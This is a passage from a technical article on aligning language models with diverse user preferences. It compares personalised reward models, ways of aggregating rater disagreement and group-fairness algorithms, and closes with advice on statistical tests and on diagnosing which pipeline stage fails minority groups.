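| A separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| Personalised reward model | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 72% | 81% | 46% |

The personalised reward model learns a shared standard along with a representation of each user. It has the best average but does worse for the minority user than a separate model does. Group Preference Optimization, which learns to predict a person's choices from a few examples, has the same average as the pooled model but does poorly for different people, a difference that a developer looking only at the average would miss. It does best for the minority user and falls below 50% for two others.

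One simulated user is weak evidence about minorities in general. The only data from real people came from five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, so the data contained little minority opinion to protect.

Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. On the dataset with the most disagreement, safety accuracy was 92% before training, 82% with separate models, and 70% with a pooled model trained on the same data. This suggests that the data lowered accuracy more than personalisation did.

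The way researchers combine disagreeing ratings also affects the result. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants judged chatbot answers on gender-related subjects for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the results:

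| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. Part of the difference may reflect the amount of training data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left a small unanimous set. But averaging also reduces the data, to one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

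The study measured toxicity, not whether minorities got the answers they wanted, but it did train separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, which is less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority vote. Agreement about toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single model for each group would still average away much of the disagreement.

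Brodkey and colleagues try to protect every named group at once. A developer lists the groups in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person can be both an experienced writer and a parent. The system needs each person's group memberships as input, both in training and in use. The algorithm keeps a recommended mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixtures for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixtures for all of the person's groups.

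The measure is *groupwise distortion*, the average utility a group would get from its own best fixed mixture divided by the average utility it actually gets. With enough data, the worst-case limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population also holds for every listed group under the algorithm. The sampling error depends on the number of respondents from the group, so a 3% group needs a panel ten times as large as a 30% group does. Adding more groups to the list requires very little extra data.

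They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. The six groups were the whole population and groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. With the algorithm, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mixture, and 1.12 for offering the four coffees at random. Training on the whole population raised average utility but left several groups worse off than random selection did.

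The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed in a reserved sample, so the benefit might be smaller for other groups. The benchmark can also miss disagreement within a group. Among experienced writers in the draft example, A has an average utility of 2.5 and B 1.5. Sending them all A gives a distortion of exactly 1, although half would rather have B. The guarantee is most useful when a group's members want the same thing, which is more likely when their weights define the group.

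### Groups that are only noise

An audit that tests enough groups will find an apparent failure somewhere by chance. If a developer runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of the groups has a real problem, there is still a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Acting on a false alarm could give some people answers they don't want.

Zhong and colleagues guard against this with a *permutation test*. They shuffle the group labels among people 10,000 times and recalculate their measure each time to see how large a result can arise when the labels are random. For an audit of many groups, the developer can record the largest gap from each shuffle and check whether the real gap exceeds 95% of them. Each person's answers have to stay together during the shuffle.

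Latent classes need a different test because the algorithm builds them to differ. A developer can fit a mixed logit with a single peak, generate artificial answers from it, and fit two classes to those answers. If the second class improves the fit about as much as it did on the real data, the classes may be divisions of a continuous range of preferences. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that inferred groups help to predict answers to new questions. They suggest including questions on which the groups agree, since any differences a model produces there are spurious.

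Strict tests can miss real differences in small groups. In a group of 12, a gap in accuracy may have to approach 30 percentage points before it is significant at the 5% level, so a negative result may only mean that the panel was too small.

### Finding the stage that failed

A developer can trace a failure by adding a simulated minority with known weights to the real panel, running every stage and checking where those weights are lost. In the earlier shrinkage example, the 3% minority's estimated weights already favoured the warm answer before aggregation, so a better aggregation rule could not have helped its members. The table lists other signs of failure.

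| Symptom | Likely stage | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The panel has so few members of a group that the interval covers almost any result | Recruitment | Recruit more members, reweight, refit and see whether the failure remains |
| Members seem to choose at random, but make the same choices when asked again | Attributes | Score a suspected missing attribute, or use members' own ratings, and see whether predictions of new choices improve |
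| The group's average is right, but the model predicts too few people who always choose the same way | Model | Compare predicted and actual shares choosing A two or three times, then try another class or a different distribution |
| Members' estimated weights lie well inside what their own answers suggest, and move outwards as they answer more | Shrinkage | Plant people with known weights and few answers, and compare the estimates with the truth |
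| The model predicts members' choices well, but the system sends them answers they don't want | Aggregation | Keep the estimated weights, change only the rule and see whether the answers change |
| A group appears in one sample or run but not in the next | Model, finding groups in noise | Shuffle the labels, or simulate a population without groups, and see how often an equally large difference appears |
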